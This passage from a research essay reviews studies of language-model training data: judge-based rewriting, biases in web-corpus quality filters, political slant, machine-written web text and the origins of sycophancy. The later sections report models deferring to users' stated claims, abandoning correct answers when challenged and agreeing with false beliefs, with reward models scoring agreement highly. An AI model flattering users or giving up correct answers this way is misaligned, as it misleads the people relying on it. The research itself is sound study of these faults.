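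Tan and colleagues also trained models from scratch on less filtered text. Ordinary next-token prediction on the original endings gave a safety score of 85.2. The same training on rewritten endings gave 96.7, and letting a judge choose between a rewrite and the model's own attempt gave 97.5. Replacing the original endings with rewrites therefore produced most of the safety gain, even without a judge.

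In the test of factual accuracy, the researchers still told the judge to assume that the real human continuation was accurate and to mark clear contradictions of it as errors, though the judge could also use general knowledge. A judge that followed this instruction might mark down the better reply in the Feynman thread.

### User-written text as an answer key

*Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, PUGC, which keeps real text as a source of knowledge but never trains the model to copy it. The researchers, from the University of Notre Dame and Amazon, start from the idea that people often post reviews, blogs and forum answers to help readers with a question.

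1. A language model grades web texts from 1 to 5, and the researchers keep those with a 4 or 5.
2. Another model writes a question that a reader of the text might have had.
3. The same model checks whether the text contains enough information to answer the question. If not, the researchers drop it.
4. The model in training writes several answers.
5. A judge model called Prometheus scores each answer eight times, with the original text in front of it as a reference.
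6. The best answer becomes the chosen text and the worst the rejected text. In a tie, the researchers choose the shortest of the best and reject the longest of the worst, to avoid rewarding length.

A model wrote both texts in every pair, so a reward can't come from recognising a human author, which spoiled the caption and story experiments. The real text can still affect which answer wins. If the real text is a review of a tent that leaks, the judge should favour an answer that mentions the leak.

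The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral assistant on about 60,000 texts and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against its own. After an adjustment for length, the assistant won 35.9% of comparisons, up from 17.1% before training. When trained instead with UltraFeedback's prompts and the same judge but no reference text, it won 26.6%. On a Mistral model with less prior training, the advantage over UltraFeedback shrank to 2 points.

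These comparisons changed both the questions and the reference, so they can't show which change helped. A test with Goodreads book reviews separates them better. Of two models trained on the same reviews, the one whose judge could see them as a reference beat the other. In a separate check on 202 pairs of answers, giving Prometheus the reference text raised its agreement with GPT-4 Turbo by an average of 8.5 points, with ties counted as half.

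Adding more texts helped a good deal, but their quality grade mattered little. This makes the method easy to extend, but raises doubt about how the judge uses its reference. Step 3 checks only whether a text could answer the question, so a shop's sales page can pass as an answer to "Is this mattress worth the price?"

### Whose values the judge brings

Both methods transfer much of the page writer's authority to a judge model. The judge has written instructions, as supporters of purpose-built data would want, but these can leave most of the decision to the judge. For quality, Tan and colleagues at Meta told the judge to pick the more coherent ending and, if both were coherent, the one that was more factual and "otherwise high quality". For safety, they asked whether a text was safe, without defining "safe". The judge's definition therefore came from its own training, which for GPT-OSS-120B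 means mostly from OpenAI's choices.

Their other judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they fine-tuned themselves. To teach it quality, they had a larger Llama model make real endings worse, and rewarded the judge for preferring the originals. This is a real-continuation rule with edited negatives, so web writing was again the standard, though indirectly. To teach it safety, they used texts on which the larger model had given the same verdict eight times out of eight. This filter removes texts on which the larger model gave inconsistent verdicts, but keeps any that it consistently got wrong.

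A judge also starts with rankings of its own, if Christian and colleagues' results for reward models apply to judges that write out their verdicts. Publishing a fuller definition of "safe" or "high quality" would let outsiders criticize it, but they would also have to test the judge for such rankings to know whether it follows the definition.

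## Whose writing counts as real

The case for real text rests partly on how many people wrote it. But a page can serve as the right answer only if someone writes it, a crawler finds it and a developer's filters keep it. Each stage excludes some kinds of writer more often than others.

### From the open web to the training set

Most web corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, the archive probably underrepresents sites with a paywall or login. It can include a mechanic's reply on an open forum but not the same advice in a private group.

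In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined how the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot became C4, a corpus used to train models such as T5. The snapshot held 1.1 billion English pages, and C4 kept a third of those pages and about 11% of the text. The filters dropped lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and every page containing a word from a blocklist originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting obscenities.

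Dodge and colleagues sorted the pages by dialect, using a model built from 60 million tweets. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Much of what it removed was harmless. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% belonged to groups that were mostly sexual, and the rest included pages about medicine and law.

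The blocklist explains only a small part of the shortage of African American English in C4. The dialect makes up 0.07% of the dataset, and restoring every blocked page would raise that to about 0.11%. Earlier filters and differences in who publishes web pages must account for most of the rest, unless the dialect model behind these estimates, which was built for tweets, misclassifies longer texts.

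Geography is just as uneven. In a random sample of 175,000 pages, 51.3% came from servers in the United States. About 27 pages, or 0.03% of the US count, came from servers in Nigeria, which has tens of millions of English speakers. Many Nigerian sites probably use foreign servers, so the true number is higher, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher to match the country's share of English speakers.

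### A quality filter is a preference

Developers then try to keep the best pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random Common Crawl pages, and favoured pages that looked like the first group. If a classifier sees equal amounts of both, its ideal score for a page $y$ is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{reference}\mid y)}{1-P(\text{reference}\mid y)}=\log\frac{p_{\text{reference}}(y)}{p_{\text{web}}(y)}$$

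This is a density ratio again, with the reference collections in place of real writing and random web pages in place of the negatives.

Such a filter can change a web norm before any model trains on the text. In the earlier corpus of half forum threads and half manuals, 27.5% of texts hedged. If a filter keeps 20% of the threads and 80% of the manuals, without anyone judging the hedging itself, only 14% of the remaining texts hedge.

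Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. They chose school newspapers because they could learn a good deal about the area the writers come from using the school's address. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, doubling local home values raised a school's average score by one percentage point, and schools in fully urban counties scored about seven points higher than those in fully rural ones. All the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools.

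Subject and style mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points.

Gururangan and colleagues also found no significant difference between the filter's scores for reliable and unreliable news outlets. For 12,100 English-language exam essays, the question a student answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's grade did. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored especially high.

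Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied more kinds of writer in *AboutMe*. They collected 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on one page, and ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site. When they kept only the top 10% of pages according to a filter modelled on Reddit links, 43% of game developers' pages survived. When they removed the bottom 10%, 31% of home inspectors' pages were removed. A filter modelled on Wikipedia favoured sopranos and conductors, and removed pages by people who called themselves "momma" at about twice its average rate. A home inspector probably knows more than a game developer about what a crack in a wall means, but such a filter makes the inspector's page less likely to be kept as training text and treated as a right answer.

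These filters don't simply favour the powerful. Nearly all of them favoured pages by individuals over pages by organisations, even on the same topic, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. Pages by people in prestigious occupations had only a small advantage, and a country's wealth made no significant difference. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe, partly because many Eastern Asian pages mix English with other languages.

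A defender of filtering can also cite *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), which found that such classifiers help by discarding the worst pages, and that the pages they keep don't closely resemble the reference set. That makes a mild filter easier to justify than a strict one. But the classifiers it tested also rated text on irrelevant features. One trained on a reference set of short texts rated shorter texts more highly, whereas the GPT-3 filter favoured long articles.

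Newer filters often rely on a language model's judgement of which text to keep. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus, keeps pages that a classifier rates as educational. That classifier learned from the ratings of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, according to *Data Caricatures* (2025). *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the makers of another corpus, DCLM, chose their classifier because it led to higher scores on tests such as MMLU. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared the two corpora and found that FineWeb-Edu produced better results on academic tests, while DCLM, whose text is more conversational, did better on common sense. A real-continuation rule doesn't itself judge quality, but the text in these corpora was already selected using an assistant model's ratings or benchmark scores.

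### Political content

Filters that favour different topics may still let through much the same opinions. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three families of open models whose training data do not overlap.

1. They sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, leaving out collections of code and mathematics.
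2. Two language models labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.
3. A third model recorded whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies, such as expanding the welfare state or restricting migration. For each policy, a dataset's stance is $(S-O)/(S+O)$, where $S$ documents support it and $O$ oppose it.
4. They asked the trained models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice tools, with 2,160 answers per statement, and averaged the answers into a stance between −1 and 1 on the same eight policies.

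| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | OLMo 3, preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

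Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The true imbalance may be larger, because in a test on news articles the labelling models identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. Still, the number of documents doesn't measure how many people hold each view, and the labelling instructions defined left and right by the positions of American parties.

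Across the eight policies, the correlation between a dataset's stances and those of the model trained on it averaged 0.88. That average covers seven model-dataset pairs, but five of them involve versions of OLMo 3. The correlation for Pythia, 0.66, was not statistically significant. For Falcon it was 0.88, with a wide 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.98 because each policy supplies only one data point.

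The choice of policies also makes a high correlation easy to get. Ceron and colleagues count four of the eight as left-leaning, and the models mostly opposed the others. Suppose a dataset and a model both lean left on all eight, each by between 0.2 and 0.8, and the strength of the dataset's lean on a policy is unrelated to the strength of the model's. The expected correlation is still about 0.89, because both have positive scores on the four left-leaning policies and negative scores on the other four. The reported 0.88 is therefore good evidence that models and their data tend to take the same side, but weak evidence about whether a stronger slant in the data produces a stronger slant in the model.

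It also cannot show that a model got its views from its own corpus. The four pretraining corpora had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so Falcon's answers would probably match Pythia's data about as well as they match Falcon's own data. Ceron and colleagues say their result is not causal. Testing for a cause would require training the same model on corpora that differ only in their politics.

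The similarity between the corpora suggests that curation has little effect on which side the text takes. It had some effect on how strongly the text takes that side, since the two least curated corpora differed significantly from OLMo 3's corpus on foreign and economic policy.

The table also casts doubt on correcting a slant by moving from web text to purpose-built data. The post-training sets contain less political text, but that text is more one-sided. The figure for preference data is harder to interpret because it is a single total that doesn't distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones.

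### How much of the text is still human

Some text treated as human was machine-made even before chatbots existed. The largest source in C4 was Google's patent site, where up to about a tenth of the patents were machine translations. The amount of machine-made text has grown enormously since then.

Four recent studies of AI-generated text online measure different things. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They corrected for AI detectors' errors, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022. For the Pew study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran one detector on 490,000 English pages and reported the results without this correction. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English-language sites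 from the Internet Archive by the date the Archive first saved them. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) covers an analysis by Graphite, a search-marketing firm, of new articles.

| Source | Pages counted | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
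| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, if dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New sites, first half of 2025 | 35% |
| Axios | New English articles, early 2026 | About half, mostly AI-written |

The gap between 32.8% and 10% is surprising, since both teams used the same detector on the same archive. Machine-written pages that the detector missed can't explain all of it. In Visokay and colleagues' tests on English text, the detector caught at least 66% of machine text, so correcting for misses would raise 10% to about 15%. The rest of the gap may come from different cut-offs for flagging a page, and from Visokay and colleagues removing menus and excluding pages with little text. The exact share is uncertain, but all four sources find a large amount of machine text in recent writing.

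Graphite's estimate of the machine-written share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that growth in the share across all pages sped up from 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points a year. Both can be true, because even if half of new pages stay machine-written, the overall share keeps rising as new pages join or replace older ones.

A rule that rewards the real continuation gives the same reward whether a person or a model wrote it. Suppose people wrote two thirds of a corpus and hedge 30% of the time, while a chatbot wrote the other third and hedges 60% of the time. The standard becomes 40%, which matches neither the people nor the chatbot.

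Using the chatbot's own attempts as the rejected texts also doesn't fully expose its habits when the chatbot wrote some of the texts treated as real. If those texts were all human, a phrase that occurs only in the chatbot's writing would have an infinitely low ideal score. If the chatbot wrote a third of them, the ideal score is log(1/3), or −1.1, which an advantage elsewhere in the text could easily outweigh.

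A chatbot's habits come partly from its post-training, so the effects of one company's preference data can enter another company's corpus as ordinary web text. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written sites scored 0.70 on a measure of positive sentiment, compared with 0.34 for other sites, and were more similar to one another in meaning. They found no significant link between the amount of AI text and factual errors, but they had only 33 monthly samples.

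These habits could build up over generations of models. Suppose people hedge at a rate of 30%, each new base model matches its corpus, and post-training then adds ten percentage points. If the latest assistant writes a quarter of each new corpus and people write the rest, the base model's rate settles at about 33%. If the assistant writes three quarters, it settles at 60%. A large share of human text therefore limits the drift.

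A developer could look for human text where machine text is rarer. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of pages on the web's most linked-to sites contain AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least linked-to and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. But the least linked-to sites include those of small businesses, local clubs and individuals, so avoiding them would raise the share of human text while making the corpus less representative of people. Wikipedia is often treated as a model of quality, but *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that AI may have written over 5% of new English Wikipedia articles.

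### What reweighting can correct

People who favour real text can reply that reweighting is a standard remedy for a skewed sample. If a group supplies a share $c$ of the corpus and should supply a share $t$, a developer can count each of its documents $t/c$ times. Developers already adjust such weights. *SmolLM2* reports a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM, though this was chosen for its test scores rather than to balance groups. Gururangan and colleagues go further and recommend collecting text from writers and genres that corpora neglect.

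This can do a lot for groups that already write a fair amount, but less for rare ones. Raising African American English in C4 from 0.07% to 7% would mean counting each page more than 100 times, so the model would learn the quirks of a few writers as if the whole community shared them. The developer also has to know who wrote what. Even among sites that describe their owners, Lucy and colleagues could assign a country to only 63%, and they didn't try to identify race or gender because few pages state them. Someone must also choose $t$, and the right share for Nigerian English depends on whether the model should represent the world's English speakers, its own users or some other group.

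Giving some documents more weight can't help with people who write nothing online, because they have no documents to weight. A developer could give extra weight to similar people who do write, such as other mechanics from the same region, but people who post may differ from those who don't in the habits a model picks up. A mechanic who answers strangers' questions about engines may be more confident, or like arguing more, than a colleague who only reads the thread.

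Purpose-built data has an advantage here because a developer can pay that colleague to judge answers, or interview someone who never writes. Few developers seem to have done this. InstructGPT's small team of contractors, for example, was a far narrower group than the people who write on the web.

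## Deference: agreeing with the person and trusting the source

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models side with the person they are talking to. In one test, a fictional user reveals an opinion about language research and asks whether the assistant agrees with a related statement. Large pretrained models strongly preferred the answer that matched the user's opinion, and reinforcement learning from human feedback made little difference. In 2023, a blogger called nostalgebraist ran the test on OpenAI's base models and found almost no such preference. The base model davinci sided with the user 53.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Only models with later instruction training clearly sided with the user. Changing the prompt format and the counting method barely changed these figures.

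Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that researchers have used the word sycophancy for two behaviours with different origins. Suppose a user writes "I think it's the belt" and then asks what is squealing. A model that shifts towards the belt is deferring to a stated claim. If the model has already answered "the pulley" and drops that answer when the user writes "Are you sure?", it is capitulating. The distinction doesn't settle the original dispute, because Anthropic and OpenAI ran the same test of deference. They trained their models on different text, which may be why their results differed.

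### Why web text teaches deference

People often quote others because they expect them to be right. If a page reports that a professor gave the answer as B, the rest of the page is more likely to treat B as the answer. A model that predicts such pages well has to use the claim as evidence, and the right amount depends on the source. Take a question with four options and a source that is right with probability $p$ and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong ones. The claim should then raise the log-odds of the named option, compared with any other, by

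$$\log\frac{3p}{1-p}$$

That is 1.95 for a source that is right 70% of the time, 0.69 for one that is right 40% of the time, 0 for one that guesses, and −1.10 for one that is right only 10% of the time. A claim from the last source should therefore lower a reader's confidence in the option it names.

Models also learn from web text to agree regardless of the evidence. A passage that expresses an opinion usually continues with more of the same opinion, because the same author is still writing or because like-minded people have gathered in one place. Perez and colleagues suggested this as an explanation for their result, and gave discussion sites such as Reddit as an example.

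A real-continuation rule with in-batch negatives would reward this agreement too. Suppose half the openings in a corpus favour diesel cars, half favour petrol, and 70% of replies side with the opening. Pro-diesel replies then make up 50% of all replies but 70% of replies to pro-diesel openings. After a pro-diesel opening, the ideal score is log(0.7/0.5) = +0.34 for a reply that agrees and log(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 for one that disagrees. A hedge that is equally common everywhere cancels out of this score, but agreement doesn't, because a reply taken from another thread agrees with the opening only by chance. This is a prediction, since none of the studies below tests a reward model built this way.

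Web pages are a less obvious source of capitulation, because someone who answers a question online and is then asked only "are you sure?" may well defend the answer or never return to the thread.

### Measuring how far a claim moves a model

A model changes its answer only if a claim outweighs how firmly it held that answer. Yao and colleagues therefore measure the two separately.

1. They give the model a multiple-choice question and read the probability it assigns to each letter.
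2. They repeat the question with one sentence in front of it that names an option, such as "I think the answer is B".
3. In each case they compute the gap, which is how far the model's original answer leads the named option:
$$\text{gap}=\log p(\text{original answer})-\log p(\text{named option})$$
4. The push is the gap without the sentence minus the gap with it. A flip occurs when the named option becomes the model's answer.

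If a sentence has a push of 2 toward a different answer, a model whose original answer has a lead of 3 keeps it and a model whose original answer has a lead of 1 drops it, even though the claim influenced both models equally.

The researchers tested 13 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. The checkpoints came from five lineages of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each starting with a base model and ending with a released assistant. The researchers used four sets of questions and 40 sentences that varied in who made the claim, how reliable the speaker was and how strongly the speaker put it.

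Post-training made the typical lead of a model's preferred answer two to twenty times as large, while accuracy changed much less. Post-trained models therefore changed their answers less often than their base models, even though they gave the claim no less weight. A developer who only counted changed answers would conclude that post-training had reduced deference. The larger lead also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

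To test whether base models already rank sources, Yao and colleagues chose ten comparisons between sentences, such as whether a professor's statement moved a model more than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Base models and the assistants trained from them agreed on which sentence had more influence in 196 of 200 cases. A user who insisted on an answer moved the models more than a professor who did, so the ranking doesn't depend only on expertise. The professor's influence relative to the user's was greater in larger Qwen2.5 base models, and in the largest, a plain statement from the professor outweighed one from the user.

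This is good evidence that deference begins in pretraining, but weaker evidence that base models judge credibility well. Mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") produced between half and all of the professor's push. In base models, a claim from the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as a mention, and a professor's claim added about one unit of log-odds to that. By the formula above, the unreliable stranger should push a model away from the claimed answer, but no sentence did this in any of the 13 checkpoints. Models discounted claims from people described as usually wrong only after post-training, and the discount was small in models of this size.

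The effect of post-training on the credit for a good source varied widely between models. In OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the professor and the user ended up with two to four units more credit than a mention, while in the Llama-3.1 models the credit stayed close to the base model's level.

### Giving in after an answer

For the conversational test, the researchers let a model answer and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They counted only questions the model had got right, and sorted them into fifths by how large a lead the model had given the right answer. The test worked on only three of the four base models, because OLMo-2 stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

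On the main set of questions, with each model's correct answers split into fifths by firmness, the base models dropped at most 20% of the answers in any fifth, except for Qwen2.5 in its two least firm fifths. They dropped almost none of their firmest answers. The released assistants dropped more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", post-trained models switched to the named option on 61% to 100% of questions. The same sentence placed before the question changed only 12% to 52% of answers. Every post-trained version of OLMo-2 abandoned all of its firmest answers, while the released Qwen2.5 assistant abandoned about a quarter. The Llama-3.1 base model also switched on about half the questions, regardless of how firm its original answer was. The contrast between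 base models and assistants is therefore much clearer for bare objections than for objections that name an answer.

Preference training can't be the only cause of capitulation, because models already capitulated after fine-tuning on example answers. Tülu-3, an assistant that the research institute Ai2 built on Llama-3.1, capitulated most at that stage, and preference training then reduced the tendency. In OLMo-2, capitulation increased at every stage. Fine-tuning on example answers is itself a real-continuation rule. If the examples include assistants that apologise and change their answer whenever a user objects, a model can learn to do the same before any rater has compared two replies. Yao and colleagues can't say which part of the training data was responsible, but such examples seem a likely cause.

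### Following models through pretraining

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked at many more points in training, testing 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them from pretraining.

1. A user gives a short first-person account and asks whether the action was morally wrong or acceptable. In one account, the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy.
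2. The researchers write the assistant's verdict themselves. They run every account twice, once with each verdict.
3. The user then states the opposite opinion, challenges the answer without naming a verdict, or makes a neutral remark about looking at the question again.
4. The model gives a second verdict. Capitulation is how much more often it abandons the planted verdict under pressure than after the neutral remark.

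During mid-training, a late part of pretraining, OLMo-3 7B became more likely to give in to an opposing opinion. At first, such an opinion made the model 24 percentage points more likely to change its verdict than a neutral remark did. Within 2,000 steps, that difference had grown to 59 points. The increase came just as the developers introduced data that included instructions.

Roughly 0.14 of the 0.35 rise came from the model keeping planted verdicts more often after the neutral remark. It abandoned 46% of them before mid-training, and Huang and Cai's figures imply that this fell to about 32% afterward. The other 0.21 came from the model yielding more often to the opposing opinion.

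The 0.59 also includes deference, because the user names a verdict. Bare challenges measure capitulation more purely, and their figure rose from −0.03 to 0.17 over the following 2,000 steps. Deference to an opinion stated before the model answered stayed at about 0.33 when the instruction data arrived. These results support the view that deference comes from ordinary text and that conversational data adds capitulation. So does earlier work on OLMo-2, cited by Huang and Cai, in which a suggested answer began to sway the model within the first few billion tokens of pretraining.

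Other lineages developed differently. Apertus v1 8B stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 at fine-tuning. Its pretraining data also contained instruction-style text, so such text doesn't always have the effect seen in OLMo-3. K2-Horizon 3.7B already deferred and capitulated at its first public checkpoint, and later pretraining produced no clear trend. Across 29 lineages, the typical change from base model to released assistant was 0.11, up or down. Because data, training time and other conditions changed together, the timelines show when the changes occurred but don't prove what caused them.

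The average also doesn't show which questions a model yields on. Hermes-3 and Meta's assistant both started from Llama-3.1 8B. On the peanut account, an opposing opinion raised Hermes-3's chance of changing its verdict from 12% to 94%, but raised the chance for Meta's assistant only from 49% to 60%.

Huang and Cai tried to predict where six released models would yield to an opposing opinion, after controlling for how each earlier checkpoint answered without pressure. Knowing where the base model yielded reduced the remaining prediction error by at most 15%. Knowing where the checkpoint from the assistant's own preference training yielded reduced it by 85% to 98%, compared with at most 44% for an assistant trained from the same base by another route. Post-training therefore largely determined where these assistants yielded, even when their base models already yielded often.

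### Where the two studies disagree

Yao and colleagues conclude that capitulation is largely absent from base models, but Huang and Cai find it before post-training in most lineages. Differences in measurement explain a good part of this disagreement.

In the first study, a model abandons its own correct answer, whereas in the second it abandons a verdict that someone else wrote and that it may never have favoured. The second study subtracts the result after a neutral remark, which helps, but the user's opinion may still push the model back towards its own view, and the measure counts this as capitulation. The second study's main test also concerns moral judgement, where another person's opinion may be a better reason to reconsider than in a question about rice production. The rise to 0.59 comes from an opposing opinion, whereas the first study's main claim concerns bare objections.

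Both teams tested Llama-3.1 8B, and Huang and Cai also ran their test on 240 factual claims. The table shows how much an opposing opinion increased changes of verdict on those claims:

| Base model | Base | Released assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.06 | Tülu-3 0.12, Meta 0.22, Hermes-3 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.20 | Tülu-3 0.13, Meta 0.09, Hermes-3 0.16 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.39 | Instruct 0.50, Think 0.68 |
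| OLMo-3 32B | 0.35 | Instruct 0.29, Think 0.33 |

The two teams' results are consistent for the model they both tested. The base model yielded little on factual claims, and every assistant built on it yielded more. But OLMo-3 7B yielded a lot even on factual claims before post-training, and the two larger base models yielded more than the assistants trained from them.

These figures come from prompts with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, while the first study used each assistant's own chat format. With the chat format, the figure for the Llama-3.1 8B base model doubles to 0.13. The sudden rise in OLMo-3 is visible only with plain labels, because the early checkpoints fail a comprehension test in the chat format.

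Measurement explains only part of the disagreement. Yao and colleagues themselves cite work by Genadi and colleagues in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time when simply challenged. The rest of the disagreement probably comes from the training data. Some developers now include instructions and dialogues in pretraining, so two "base models" may have seen very different amounts of conversation with an assistant. If so, the kind of document matters more than the name of the training stage, and a developer who applies a real-continuation rule to assistant dialogues could teach a model to give in without collecting any preference labels.

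### Raters' taste for agreement

Before these studies, the usual explanation for sycophancy was that raters reward it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided much of the evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all now long out of date. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

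To find out what raters had rewarded, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then used these features to predict which answer the rater had chosen, and was right 71.3% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

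The team also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a reply that agreed with the user higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. People also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably on hard misconceptions. These raters weren't the users who held the false beliefs, and they couldn't look anything up.

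The agreeing replies had an advantage in this test because a reward model had picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the brief corrections were simple statements written by people. The result shows that a persuasive false answer can beat a plain true one, but it is weaker evidence of how often raters meet such answers in ordinary work.

Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning against the Claude 2 reward model. But using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy at the start of reinforcement learning, and concluded that pretraining and fine-tuning had probably contributed.

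### When preference training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a reward will increase agreement with a false claim. They start from the earlier formula for the best possible result of preference training, which multiplies each reply's probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales. Let $p$ be the share of replies that agree with the claim before training. The change in that share is

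$$p_{\text{after}}-p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing replies, $m_0$ is the average over correcting ones, and $Z$ is the average over all replies. Agreement grows exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Under weak training, this nearly always means that agreeing replies have the higher average reward, but under strong training, agreement can grow even if their average is lower, because a few of them have very high rewards.

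The factor $p(1-p)$ makes the effect of preference training depend on what the model learned earlier. Suppose every agreeing reply gets a reward 0.5 higher than every correcting one, and $\beta=2$. The odds of agreement then rise by a factor of $e$, or 2.72. A model that agreed 30% of the time before would agree 54% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time would reach only 2.7%. A biased reward therefore increases agreement more in a model that has already learned some deference from web text.

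The bias in the reward comes from comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. If the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, it gives agreeing replies a higher average reward when the average log-odds of raters choosing them are above zero. That average can be negative even if raters prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, raters might choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing reply is outrageous. The average log-odds are then (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09, so correcting replies get a slightly higher average reward.

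To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers used factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then let a fine-tuned model answer freely and used a reward model to choose among its replies. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher on average, and reduced it on the others.

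This helps explain the mixed results across checkpoints. Preference training can raise or lower agreement depending on the reward. In this test, the reward favoured correction on most prompts but agreement on a large minority, which is a weakness of preference data.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because they like a supportive tone or share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are a large part of the cause, the problem should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. They haven't tested this conjecture.

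They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement, a penalty subtracted from the reward of any reply that endorses a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would keep agreement at 30%, so the model would retain whatever deference it had before preference training. The method also requires detecting agreement reliably, which is hard when a reply only implies it.

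### Comparing assistants with people

If assistants agree with users more than other people do, human replies could help correct this. Yao and colleagues describe ELEPHANT, a benchmark from Cheng and colleagues (2025) that defines sycophancy as protecting a person's "face", or wish to be seen in a good light, more than is warranted. Across 11 models, assistants did this 45 percentage points more often than people on average. In 48% of cases, they affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. Cheng and colleagues also found that preference datasets reward sycophantic replies.

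A 45-point difference would give a real-continuation rule a strong training signal. Suppose people protect a user's face in 30% of replies and an assistant does so in 75%. If a developer treats the human replies as chosen and the assistant's as rejected, a face-saving reply scores log(0.30/0.75) = −0.92 and any other reply scores log(0.70/0.25) = +1.03. Human text, which taught a base model to defer, would then train an assistant to flatter less. But, as with the captions and stories, the rule would also reward other differences between people and the assistant, including any tendency of strangers on forums to be curt or unkind to someone asking for help.

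## Hedging: when writers say they are unsure

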